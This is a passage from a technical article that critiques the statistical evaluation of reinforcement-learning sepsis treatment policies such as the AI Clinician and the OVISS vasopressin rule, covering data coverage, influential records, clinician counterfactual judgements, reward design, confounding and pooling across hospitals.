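$$d_{it}=\sqrt{(f^{\text{advised}}_{it}-f^{\text{given}}_{it})^2+(v^{\text{advised}}_{it}-v^{\text{given}}_{it})^2}.$$

They averaged this over the stay and used the average to predict outcomes, adjusting for age, organ failure score, existing illnesses, lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. They developed the method on 25,370 MIMIC-IV stays and repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, without adjusting for existing illnesses.

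The table shows how much each outcome changed when the distance rose by one standard deviation. For death, the figures are changes in log-odds, so 0.48 means the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high.

| Policy trained on | Death, MIMIC-IV | Death, Amsterdam | Hours to end of shock, MIMIC-IV | Hours to end of shock, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | 0.54 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
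| Survival | 0.50 | 0.58 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Organ failure and lactate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Early-warning score | 0.31 | 0.31 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Nothing (random treatment) | −0.01 | 0.24 | −4.2 | −3.3 |

Including a random policy was a good decision, and in MIMIC-IV it passed the test for mortality, with a coefficient of about zero. But in Amsterdam, patients whose care was further from random advice died more often (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37), and the coefficient was not far below that of the policy trained on the early-warning score. In both databases, patients whose care was further from random advice also came out of shock sooner. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, but that description doesn't fit the ones for shock, which have the same sign in both databases and intervals well away from zero.

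The distance measure itself probably explains much of this. If dose levels run from 0 to 4, a patient on level 0 is on average two levels from a random choice, while a patient on level 2 is 1.2 levels away. Patients who got little treatment are therefore far from the random policy, and they tend to be the ones whose shock ended early. If a policy usually advises low doses, the patients far from it are instead mostly those who got a lot of treatment.

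The study's definition of shock adds to the problem, because it counts a patient as in shock whenever a vasopressor is running. If clinicians give the drug against the policy's advice, the distance from that advice and the recorded duration of shock both rise, even if the drug doesn't affect recovery. Days without organ support, another of the study's outcomes, have the same flaw. The policy trained on discharge summaries did no better than the one trained on survival when compared on mortality, which doesn't have this flaw.

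The adjustment improves on an unadjusted plot by removing differences in how sick patients were at the start, as far as the listed measurements capture them. It doesn't remove differences that develop later. Two patients can start out alike, and then one patient's blood pressure collapses on the second day and they receive a high dose of norepinephrine. If the policy advises less, that patient's distance from the policy rises along with their risk of death, and the regression attributes the extra risk to disagreement with the policy. Tan and colleagues say their results are associations and that some confounding may remain.

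The single score also hides the vasopressor decisions. A patient whose vasopressor dose was two levels off in three of 12 windows has an average distance of 0.5, and so does a patient whose fluid dose was one level off in six windows. Since most patients never receive a vasopressor, fluid probably accounts for much of the score. The study also doesn't include a policy that never treats. The distance from that policy would be $\sqrt{f^2+v^2}$, which measures how much treatment the patient got. Comparing its coefficient with those of the other policies would show how much the other coefficients reflect sicker patients getting more treatment.

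A regression on individual decisions would test the vasopressor advice more directly. Take each window in which a patient is not yet on a vasopressor. Let $A=1$ if the clinician starts one, $P=1$ if the policy advises it, and $X$ be the patient's condition just before the decision:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{death})}{1-\Pr(\text{death})}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2P+\beta_3AP+\gamma^{\top}X.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the association between starting the drug and death when the policy advises against starting it, and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ is the association when the policy advises starting it. If the policy picks out patients who benefit, $\beta_1+\beta_3$ should be negative. For a random policy, $\beta_3$ should be close to zero, so the team can use one to check the analysis. The standard errors must account for patients who appear in many windows.

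Unrecorded reasons for treatment can still bias both associations. The model also can't estimate $\beta_1+\beta_3$ if clinicians never started a vasopressor when the policy advises one.

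## Having clinicians examine recommendations that rest on few patients

A patient's notes often contain reasons for treatment that are missing from a table of vital signs. A clinician who reads them may find that a blood pressure reading was wrong, or that the family had decided to stop treatment. Statistics on a handful of patients can't reveal either, because they are calculated from the records as given. However, the notes can't show whether a different dose would have saved the patient. Reviewers also tend to judge advice by current practice, so they may reject a good recommendation because it is unusual.

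### Reading whole patient records

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to review policies that, like the AI Clinician, were learned from a model of how patients change between time windows. The team selects patients in states where the policy recommends a treatment that is much more aggressive than usual care and that clinicians rarely gave. It also selects patients who died but whom the model predicts would have survived under the policy. The team simulates several courses for each patient, and a clinician compares them with the patient's real course and notes. The team then checks whether any oddity recurs across the dataset.

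Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. In 15 states, clinicians had given the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. In one of these states, where measurements were mostly normal, clinicians usually gave about 30 mL of fluid, just enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min.

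The patient they examined in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and went home five days after the operation. Clinicians had already stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both, at the risk of overloading her with fluid. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. In practice, clinicians would wean her off the drug and monitor her before she left.

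The recommendation was based on six patients who received the rare treatment, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died (8%). If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is no evidence that the rare treatment is better.

In the 100 states where clinicians gave the recommended treatment least often, the recommendations rested on an average of 6.4 records each, compared with 154.5 for the usual treatment. Usual care included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87.

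The early discharges were also widespread. Among real patients who left intensive care and survived, 4.9% were on a vasopressor in their last window, compared with 52.8% of simulated patients. Ji and colleagues traced part of the problem to data processing. Records stopped after 20 windows, and the program entered the patient's 90-day outcome as if the stay had ended there. The model therefore gave patients who were still very sick a fair chance of leaving at any time. Komorowski's group had checked average lengths of stay in 2019, but an average can look right despite this error.

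A second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. He survived in all five simulated courses, although changing his fluids and vasopressors could hardly have prevented his death. The team picked both patients because they were extreme, so the cases don't show how often the model fails. The counts across the dataset are much stronger evidence.

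### Vasopressors in the last hours of life

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained sepsis policies on MIMIC-III with one-hour windows and nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with much smaller rewards for changes in organ failure. Among patients who died, the policies consistently recommended vasopressors in near-death states, and more often as death approached. Clinicians gave vasopressors about 40% of the time, and this share fell rapidly in the last ten hours.

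The researchers tried a different algorithm, changed how often training used near-death records, and combined several networks by voting or averaging. The pattern remained, including in patients held out from training, so a quirk of one algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. But all the versions used the same hospital's records and the same reward, so an error in either would affect them all.

Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that such patients might benefit from more vasopressor, but they don't conclude that the physicians were wrong. Families often decide with the physician to stop life-prolonging treatment, and the training data didn't include those decisions.

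For example, suppose 100 patients share a state with very low blood pressure. Forty receive a vasopressor, and 24 of them (60%) die. The other 60 don't receive one. Clinicians have withdrawn treatment from 40 of these 60, all of whom die, and 10 of the remaining 20 also die. Mortality without the drug is then 83%, so the drug appears to save lives. Excluding the 40 patients whose treatment was withdrawn, mortality is 50% without the drug and 60% with it.

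A reviewer should test several explanations:

| Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| Clinicians had withdrawn treatment | Comfort-care orders and notes, with their times; whether the advice changes when training leaves out the windows after that decision |
| The drug had stopped working, or the patient was dying of something it can't treat | Earlier doses and the response to them; cause of death |
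| The infusion continued but staff stopped charting it | Original times of the infusion entries and of death |
| Few similar patients went with or without the drug | Number of distinct patients in each group, including survivors |
| The comparison selects patients by their later death, which clinicians couldn't know | Advice and practice for everyone in the same state |
| The choice of patients distorted the outcomes | Results with the patients whom the study excluded because they left intensive care but died later in hospital |
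| Clinicians gave too little vasopressor | Whether low pressure went untreated while the aim was still survival |

Ruling out the other explanations makes the last one more credible, but the notes can't show that more vasopressor would have helped. The policies' uncertainty also rose as patients neared death, partly because the records contain few such states.

Removing suspected comfort-care patients by a simple rule can create another bias. The AI Clinician's code excludes patients who had received a vasopressor, were off it at the end of their record, and died within 24 hours. This rule removes deaths only among patients who received the drug, which could make the drug look safer than it was. The time of a documented comfort-care decision is a better basis for exclusion.

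### Finding the records that drive an estimate

A reviewer with little time should start with the records that matter most to the result. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define a record's influence as the change in a policy's estimated value when the record is removed:

$$I_j=\hat V_{-j}-\hat V.$$

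For fitted Q evaluation, a record is one transition, meaning a state, the treatment given, and what followed. For importance sampling, it is a patient's whole stay. With weighted importance sampling, the influence is

$$I_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i-w_j}\,\bigl(\hat V-R_j\bigr),$$

so a patient matters most when they have a large weight and an outcome far from the average.

The team flags any record whose removal would change the estimate by more than a set amount, such as 5%. A clinician then decides whether each flagged record shows a typical response to treatment. If it doesn't, the team can correct or remove the record and recalculate, limit its claims to patients whose estimates don't depend on it, or declare the evaluation unreliable. If the model predicts from similar patients, the team doesn't need a clinician to judge an influential transition that leads to a state where no similar patient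 received the treatment the policy recommends next. In that case, the data can't evaluate the policy.

In the invented cohort, 13 of 400 patients match a three-window vasopressor policy, and four of them died. Removing one patient who died lowers estimated mortality from 31% to 25%, and removing a survivor raises it to 33%. If survival scores 100 and death −100, removing any of the 13 patients changes the policy's estimated value by more than the 5% threshold. Only removing a patient who died does so if survival scores 1 and death 0. A threshold in percentage points of mortality would not depend on these scores.

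Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care patients with acute low blood pressure, using 346 MIMIC-III stays for evaluation. The policy gave each patient the treatment most common among similar patients. Six of the 6,863 transitions exceeded the 5% influence threshold, including one with an influence of 29%. That transition showed a sharp fall in blood pressure with no treatment, but the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after. An intensive-care specialist judged the reading to be an error or a harmless brief dip. In another transition, the patient deteriorated suddenly but treatment was recorded one step late, which the specialist attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected these two records, the method no longer flagged either transition.

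These corrections are useful, but fixing only influential records can push the estimate in the direction a team wants. Reviewers should therefore not know whether each record raises or lowers the estimate.

Finding no influential records can also be falsely reassuring. In the invented state where none of 400 patients received norepinephrine, removing any one patient changes the weighted estimate by at most 0.2 points because the estimate contains no information about the drug.

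### Explaining a policy through prototype patients

Influence points to individual records, while Matsson and Johansson look for the kinds of patient for whom a policy differs from care. Their behaviour model compares each patient's history with a small set of real patients, called prototypes, which the learning algorithm selects. A neural network turns a history $h$ into a list of numbers $z(h)$, and the estimated probability of treatment $a$ is

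$$\hat\mu(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(c_a+\sum_j B_{aj}\,e^{-\lVert z_j-z(h)\rVert^2}\Bigr).$$

Here $z_j$ is prototype $j$, $B_{aj}$ is how much a patient's resemblance to that prototype raises or lowers the chance of the treatment, and $c_a$ is a constant. A clinician can read the prototypes' charts and compare what clinicians and the policy would do for each. The team can also divide the policy's estimated value among the prototypes to see which patients account for an apparent benefit.

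They applied this to MIMIC-III sepsis patients with ten prototypes, using the two closest for each prediction. Weighted importance sampling had scored both the AI Clinician and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the clinicians. As in earlier studies, the estimate for the no-treatment policy left out most of the sickest patients. One prototype, a patient who was treated aggressively and was probably severely ill, made this easy to see.

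For two other prototypes, the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluid with a low vasopressor dose, a combination that, according to the behaviour model, clinicians never gave to such patients. At the third window, the AI Clinician appeared to have a slight advantage in patients resembling one of these two prototypes. Matsson and Johansson warn that the data may not support evaluating the AI Clinician in those patients. A clinician can understand that problem more easily than a low effective sample size for the whole cohort.

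With only ten prototypes, the model predicted 57% of clinicians' treatments, compared with 62% for an unrestricted network of the same type. In a sepsis simulator where values range from −1 to 1, estimates from a simpler version of the prototype model were off by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary network. Both errors are equivalent to at least 20 percentage points of mortality, so the estimates aren't trustworthy, even though the prototypes can show where evidence is missing.

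### Asking clinicians what would have happened

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) add clinicians' judgements to the estimate. A clinician reads a record up to a decision and estimates how the patient would have fared on a treatment they didn't receive. The clinician doesn't need to know what the policy recommends, and so is less tempted to defend or attack it.

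The team can't simply add these judgements as extra patients. Suppose one patient survives and another dies, whatever their treatment, so survival under any policy is 50%. If a clinician judges an alternative treatment only for the survivor, the enlarged dataset has two survivals in three records. Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's weight between the real outcome and the judgements, so that every patient still counts once. When clinicians have judged every alternative and the weight is split equally, the estimate for a single decision is

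$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{b\ne a_i}\pi(b\mid s_i)\,g_{ib}\Bigr],$$

where $g_{ib}$ is the judged outcome for patient $i$ on treatment $b$. If the policy always gives the same treatment, this uses the real outcome for patients who received it and a judgement for everyone else.

We can apply this to the 13 matching patients by treating the three-window vasopressor course as one treatment and assuming its true mortality is 30%. Clinicians judge how the other 387 patients would have done on it. For simplicity, we assume the judgements are independent and vary as much as real outcomes.

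| Evidence (invented cohort) | Estimated mortality | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 matching patients, 4 deaths | 31% | ±25 points |
| With 387 judgements that are right on average | 30% | ±4.5 points |
| With 387 judgements that are 10 points too low on average | 20% | ±4 points |

The variance falls because the estimate now averages 400 values instead of 13. This divides the variance by about 31 and the width of the interval by the square root of 31, or 5.5. Bias doesn't shrink with more judgements. If they are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average and a share $\mu$ of patients really received the treatment, the estimate shifts by

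$$(1-\mu)\,\varepsilon=0.968\times10\approx9.7\text{ points}.$$

The interval in the last row excludes the true mortality. Using the judgements still gives a lower average squared error than using the 13 patients alone, as long as the judgements' bias is below about 13 points, but the narrow interval would badly mislead a reader.

Assuming that the judgements are independent also makes the interval too narrow. If three clinicians make all 387 judgements and their personal leanings typically differ by 8 points, their average still has an uncertainty of $8/\sqrt3$, or 4.6 points, however many patients they judge. That alone would roughly double the width of the interval.

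Tang and Wiens tested the method on 50 simulated sepsis datasets of 1,000 patients each, with values from −1 to 1. Accurate judgements reduced the typical error from 0.113 to 0.013. For a sequence of decisions, however, a judgement has to predict the outcome if the policy also makes every later decision. Clinicians are more likely to assume ordinary care afterwards, and such judgements gave an error of 0.070. A correction based on a model of the patients reduced this to 0.028. The effective sample size was 994 with both the accurate and the biased judgements, so it cannot be used to detect the bias.

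The judgements in these experiments came from the simulator, not from clinicians. In the invented cohort, each of the 120,000 windows has 24 alternatives to the treatment given. Clinicians would have to make 2.88 million judgements to cover them all, so a team would have to choose a few important decisions for them to examine. Tang and Wiens recommend the method only for policies that have already passed the checks on existing records.

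### Keeping biased judgements from shifting the estimate

Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *CANDOR* that using imperfect judgements can make estimates worse than using none. They propose using judgements only in the regression part of a doubly robust estimate, and correcting that part's prediction with weighted real outcomes. For a single decision with known treatment probabilities, the estimate is right on average even when the judgements are biased, as long as clinicians sometimes gave the treatment.

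For the 13 matching patients, this gives 31% with an interval of about ±25 points, the same as the earlier doubly robust estimate, however accurate the judgements are. A team therefore has to choose between a narrow interval that relies on the judgements being unbiased and a wide one that doesn't.

Mandyam and colleagues also tested the methods on potassium dosing in MIMIC-IV, using a language model to predict potassium levels after doses that patients hadn't received. With 100 such predictions, their estimator had the lowest error, and the weighting method from 2023 had the highest. *APRIL* (2025) also used language models to predict laboratory results in MIMIC-IV, and found the greatest improvement where the new policy differed most from recorded care. It examined routine treatments with well-established guidelines and fairly predictable responses. Early norepinephrine has neither, so these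 results provide little evidence about whether a language model or a clinician could predict deaths among patients who receive it.

Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how many judgements are worth buying for this kind of estimate. If $n_f$ real patients inform the regression, outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, and judgements have extra variance $\Delta$, the first judgement doesn't make that treatment's contribution to the error worse if

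$$\varepsilon^2\le(1-\mu)\left(\frac{n_f+1}{n_f}\,\sigma^2-\Delta\right).$$

Suppose another 13 treated patients are available to train the regression, mortality is 30% and $\Delta=0$. The first judgement helps if its bias is below 47 points, and further judgements keep helping if the bias is below about 9 points. The best number of judgements is about 47 when the bias is 10 points and three when it is 20 points. Yet even a perfect regression would reduce the standard error only from 13.3 to 12.8 points, so clinicians' time may be better spent elsewhere. In a simulated clinical task, Xiang and colleagues reduced the average squared error by about 21% by spreading a fixed budget over treatments and sources. Opposite biases in different sources can also partly cancel out.

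All these calculations require an estimate of the bias. To get one, a team can ask clinicians to predict outcomes for patients who did receive the treatment, with the outcomes hidden, and compare the predictions with what happened. With 13 patients, the measured bias would be uncertain by about 25 points either way, too much to detect a bias of 10. The test is much more precise for common fluid decisions, but clinicians who predict outcomes well for familiar treatments may still be wrong about a vasopressor they rarely start so early.

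## Narrowing the question and adding hospitals

If only 13 patients match a policy, better statistics and careful chart review can do little to help. A team can instead ask a narrower question for which it has more relevant records, or add hospitals where clinicians treat similar patients differently. Both steps can improve coverage, but each either changes which patients or treatments the answer applies to or adds an assumption.

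### Keeping patients who could have had either treatment

In the invented cohort, a team can keep only the 4,000 patients with low blood pressure, half of whom received norepinephrine. Mortality was 5 percentage points lower with the drug, with an interval of about 3 points either way. The team no longer has to guess how the 6,000 more stable patients, none of whom received the drug, would have fared on it. But an early-vasopressor policy would mostly change the treatment of those 6,000, so the restricted analysis can't show whether the policy is a good idea for them.

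Real patients rarely divide so neatly, so statisticians usually work with the propensity score $e(x)$, the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment. For a single yes-or-no decision, this is the behaviour policy under another name. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, review the main ways of using it when coverage is poor. Trimming drops patients whose score is too close to 0 or 1. Overlap weighting gives each treated patient a weight of $1-e(x)$ and each untreated patient a weight of $e(x)$, so patients count most when clinicians were evenly divided about them. In general, the analysis estimates

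$$\tau_h=\frac{\mathbb E[h(x)\,\tau(x)]}{\mathbb E[h(x)]},$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of treatment in patients like $x$. For the whole population $h(x)=1$. Trimming sets $h(x)$ to 0 outside the chosen limits, and overlap weighting uses $h(x)=e(x)[1-e(x)]$.

The choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose three equally large groups of patients have a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of getting norepinephrine. The drug raises mortality by 5 percentage points in the first group, has no effect on it in the second, and lowers it by 5 points in the third.

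| Analysis (invented numbers) | Share of each group in the answer | Change in mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |
| Trimmed to scores of 5–95% | 0%, 50%, 50% | −2.5 points |
| Overlap weights | 3%, 26%, 71% | −3.4 points |

All three results are correct for the patients they describe. A hospital would be wrong only if it used the last figure to justify giving norepinephrine to everyone, including the first group, which the drug harms. A team should therefore publish a description of the patients it dropped or gave little weight, along with the usual table of those it kept.

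Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, trimmed a real cohort this way. They compared norepinephrine alone with adding vasopressin or epinephrine in the first three hours of shock. They dropped 620 of 3,035 MIMIC-IV patients, whose estimated probability of receiving any of the three options was below 1% or above 99%. Among patients on low doses, the estimated effect of adding epinephrine on mortality was −10.9 percentage points with trimming and −19.0 without it.

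Narrowing a question in time also limits which decisions the answer can inform. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a 2026 study of patients with cirrhosis, compared starting vasopressin within six hours with withholding it for those six hours. Patients in the second group could still get it later. The neutral result is evidence against routine early use to protect the kidneys, but it doesn't address whether to add the drug on the second day.

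### Replacing 25 doses with one decision

If the policy decides only whether to start a drug, the invented cohort has 2,000 vasopressor starts to learn from. That averages about three for each of the 700 states, so the team still needs fewer states or a model that shares information between them.

A yes-or-no policy omits the dose, which is a serious loss for norepinephrine but matters less for vasopressin, because clinicians often give vasopressin at a fixed rate. The effect of starting vasopressin also depends on how clinicians then manage fluid and norepinephrine, which the policy leaves to them. If another hospital manages these differently, the same advice could have a different effect there.

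### The OVISS study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest sepsis study to combine these steps. It examined when to add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. Including only these patients removes the AI Clinician's hardest coverage problem, which came from patients who were nowhere near needing a vasopressor. It also means that the rule can't advise on when to start norepinephrine.

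The study used 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The training data came from five University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospitals, and the external data came from MIMIC-IV, the multi-hospital eICU database and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC).

| Dataset | Hospitals | Patients | Given vasopressin | Median norepinephrine dose when clinicians started it (µg/kg/min) | On a ventilator at onset of shock |
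|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 5 | 4,236 | 1,059 | 0.14 | 19% |
| MIMIC-IV | 1 | 3,056 | 1,485 | 0.28 | 1% |
| eICU | 208 | 910 | 179 | 0.68 | 8% |
| UPMC | 18 | 6,251 | 1,522 | 0.60 | 57% |

Kalimouttou and colleagues split the UCSF patients at random into 70% for training, 15% for testing during development and 15% (628 patients) for internal validation. They divided each stay into one-hour windows, starting an hour after shock began. A record ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or reached 120 hours.

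The state combined baseline characteristics, such as age and existing illnesses, with 14 measurements updated every hour. These included blood pressure, lactate, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose, fluid given so far, and ventilator and dialysis use. The action in each window was whether to start vasopressin.

The reward mixed survival with short-term improvement. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 appraisal by Hrishee Vaidya for intensive-care clinicians, lists the points:

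| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure raised to at least 65 mm Hg over the next four hours | +1 |
| Lower organ failure score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

The discount factor was 0.99 per hour. The learning algorithm was fitted Q iteration, which resembles fitted Q evaluation but calculates values as if the action with the highest estimated value were taken in every later window, instead of the action a fixed policy would take.

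The team then applied the finished rule to the 10,217 patients in the other three datasets. This external validation tests whether the result depends on the particular hospitals that supplied the training data. The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points per patient higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 internal patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

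A separate regression compared hours in which care agreed with the rule to hours in which it didn't, adjusting for changes in how sick patients were during their stay. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91) and of starting dialysis or similar kidney support (0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). The second interval looks too narrow, because fewer than 2,000 of the external patients received such support, which should give an interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.51 at its narrowest.

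### What the gap between 87% and 31% means

The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the 10,217 external patients (87%), while clinicians gave it to 3,186 (31%). At least 5,698 patients therefore never received the drug the rule recommended for them. Thousands of patients on norepinephrine did get vasopressin, so the gap isn't structural, but they mostly got it at other times and in worse condition.

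The rule's median starting point was four hours after the onset of shock, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min and a lactate of 2.5 mmol/L. Clinicians' median starting point was five hours after onset, at 0.37 µg/kg/min and 3.6 mmol/L. At UPMC, half of the rule's 5,422 starts came at norepinephrine doses of 0.20 µg/kg/min or less, compared with about a quarter of the clinicians' 1,522 starts. In that range, there was roughly one real start for every seven the rule advised.

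Timing cuts the evidence further. Of 2,362 patients who were advised vasopressin and received it at some point, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule chose. That is at most 4% of the 8,884. Importance weighting has to learn what happens when clinicians follow the advice to start from those few, and their weights are likely to be large and unequal. If clinicians start the drug in 3% of patients each hour and the rule waits until the fourth hour, a matching patient has a weight of

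$$\frac{1}{0.97^3\times0.03}\approx 37.$$

Reducing 25 actions to two left more usable data for evaluating a policy, but the one-hour windows then offset much of that gain. The main article reports no effective sample size, which would have shown how much of the gain remained.

The regression needs less exact agreement, since it can use every hour of a stay. In many of those hours, though, agreement only means that the rule did not recommend starting the drug and the clinician did not start it. In a more relevant comparison, Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis in patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it, and they report similar results.

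### Criticism of OVISS

Much of the published criticism concerns the reward. Vaidya calculates that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and one who dies after 44 hours both score 24 points for survival. After discounting, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, at about 23 points against 21. The other rewards may reverse this, but a rule trained on such a score isn't trained only to save lives.

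Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, also warn that small hourly rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. One of these rewards favours vasopressin almost automatically. The drug lets clinicians lower the norepinephrine dose, which earns a point and can earn three more because the organ failure score depends on that dose. Giving vasopressin could therefore earn these points even if it saved no lives.

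The difference of 31 points is hard to interpret for the same reason. About 41% of the external patients died, so preventing every death would remove only about 8 points of death penalties. If the 31 is on the scale in the table, most of it must come from the hourly rewards. Murray and colleagues suggest retraining with a reward in which mortality dominates. Kalimouttou and colleagues did try weighting every component equally, and the result was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance with two-hour windows. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

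Vaidya's most serious point about coverage is that fitted Q iteration can choose an action nobody took in a given state, and the study did not penalise this. It also used none of the restrictions described earlier. Vaidya also asks how accurately the team modelled the clinicians' behaviour and what share of the regression weights it had to cap.

*Hidden confounding.* Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. An E-value is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to explain a result away. Because death was common in this cohort, the usual first step is to convert the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root, which gives 0.90. Its inverse, $r=1.11$, then goes into

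$$E=r+\sqrt{r(r-1)}=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46.$$

A hidden factor could account for the whole estimate if it made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive care that differed from the rule and 1.46 times as likely to die. Two ratios of only about 1.27 would be enough to extend the interval to "no effect" (the same calculation with 0.91 in place of 0.81).

The paper presents the E-value as support for its results. Murray and colleagues read it as a sign that fairly small unrecorded differences could matter. Their reading is better because the records lacked the source of infection and when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly have a strong enough effect to change the results.

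The study's two other checks for hidden bias found none, but one of them had little chance of finding any. It tested whether agreement with the rule predicted dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. That might expose a programming error, but it can't detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour than in an even one.

The second check tested the simplest early policy in the study, which was to give everyone vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. It showed no benefit, with an odds ratio for death of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This casts doubt on the popular interpretation that OVISS shows earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, which the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah gave in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. She is right, though, that the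 study doesn't show that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians.

The learned rule in OVISS also beat three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin later than current guidance recommends, which makes them easy to beat. They propose comparing against rules that start it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min, at a lactate above 2 mmol/L, or six hours after the onset of shock. If one of those did as well as the learned rule, a hospital would not need the algorithm.

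If an odds ratio of 0.81 were the causal effect over the whole stay, it would lower mortality from 41% to about 36%. Murray and colleagues cite randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs with a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), which would lower mortality to about 39%. The trials didn't use the rule to choose patients and treatment times, so the larger effect is possible, but their smaller pooled effect is a reason for caution.

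Zhang and colleagues found no support for early vasopressin in patients on low doses of norepinephrine. In MIMIC-IV, adding vasopressin in the first three hours was associated with mortality 7.3 points higher (−0.5 to +15.6) in patients on less than 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent, and 4.9 points lower (−20.1 to −0.5) in those on higher doses. This is roughly the opposite of what you would expect from the OVISS rule. The evidence isn't strong, because neither result survived correction for the number of subgroups tested and the E-value for vasopressin in the whole cohort was only 1.24. Zhang and colleagues also mention another observational study that favoured starting vasopressin within six hours.

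The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's commentary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), was more enthusiastic, calling OVISS "outstanding and well-designed". Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use, and they don't appear to have published a reply to the criticisms. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review from May 2026, found that all the evidence for adding vasopressin early was still observational or came from reanalysing trials designed for other questions. However, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised comparison of a lower and a higher threshold for starting vasopressin.

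### How another hospital can fill a gap

Suppose hospital A never gives vasopressin in some state and hospital B gives it to half of its patients there. With equal numbers of patients, the combined records have a treatment probability of 25%. In general,

$$\mu_{\text{pooled}}(a\mid s)=\sum_h P(h\mid s)\,\mu_h(a\mid s),$$

where $\mu_h$ is the behaviour policy at hospital $h$ and $P(h\mid s)$ is the chance that a patient in state $s$ came from there. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) describes methods that build the pooled probability this way when privacy rules stop hospitals from sharing individual records. They ease poor coverage within a single hospital, but add a model of which patients go where, and that model can be wrong.

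Pooling also assumes that patients in the same state at A and B would do equally well on the same treatment. Suppose none of 1,000 patients at A receive vasopressin, and 20% die. At B, 500 of 1,000 patients receive it, and 30% die with or without it because they are sicker in ways the database doesn't record. Pooled mortality is 30% with the drug (150 of 500) and 23% without it (350 of 1,500), so a drug with no effect on mortality appears to cause about 7 extra deaths per 100 patients.

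Comparing patients only within B removes the error but again leaves hospital A without coverage. The pooled records can inform A's decisions only if the drug would work there as it does at B. Comparing outcomes in untreated patients partly tests whether the hospitals are comparable. In this example, mortality without vasopressin is 20% at A and 30% at B, so the team should not pool the two hospitals' records.

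Federated methods, which combine summaries from each hospital, have the same problem. *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data* (2021) found that methods for combining results must account for differences between sites in both treatment and outcomes. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (2025) proposes using the data to select compatible hospitals. This can detect hospitals whose results visibly differ, but if only one hospital gave the treatment, its results can't be compared with any others.

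### When more hospitals don't help

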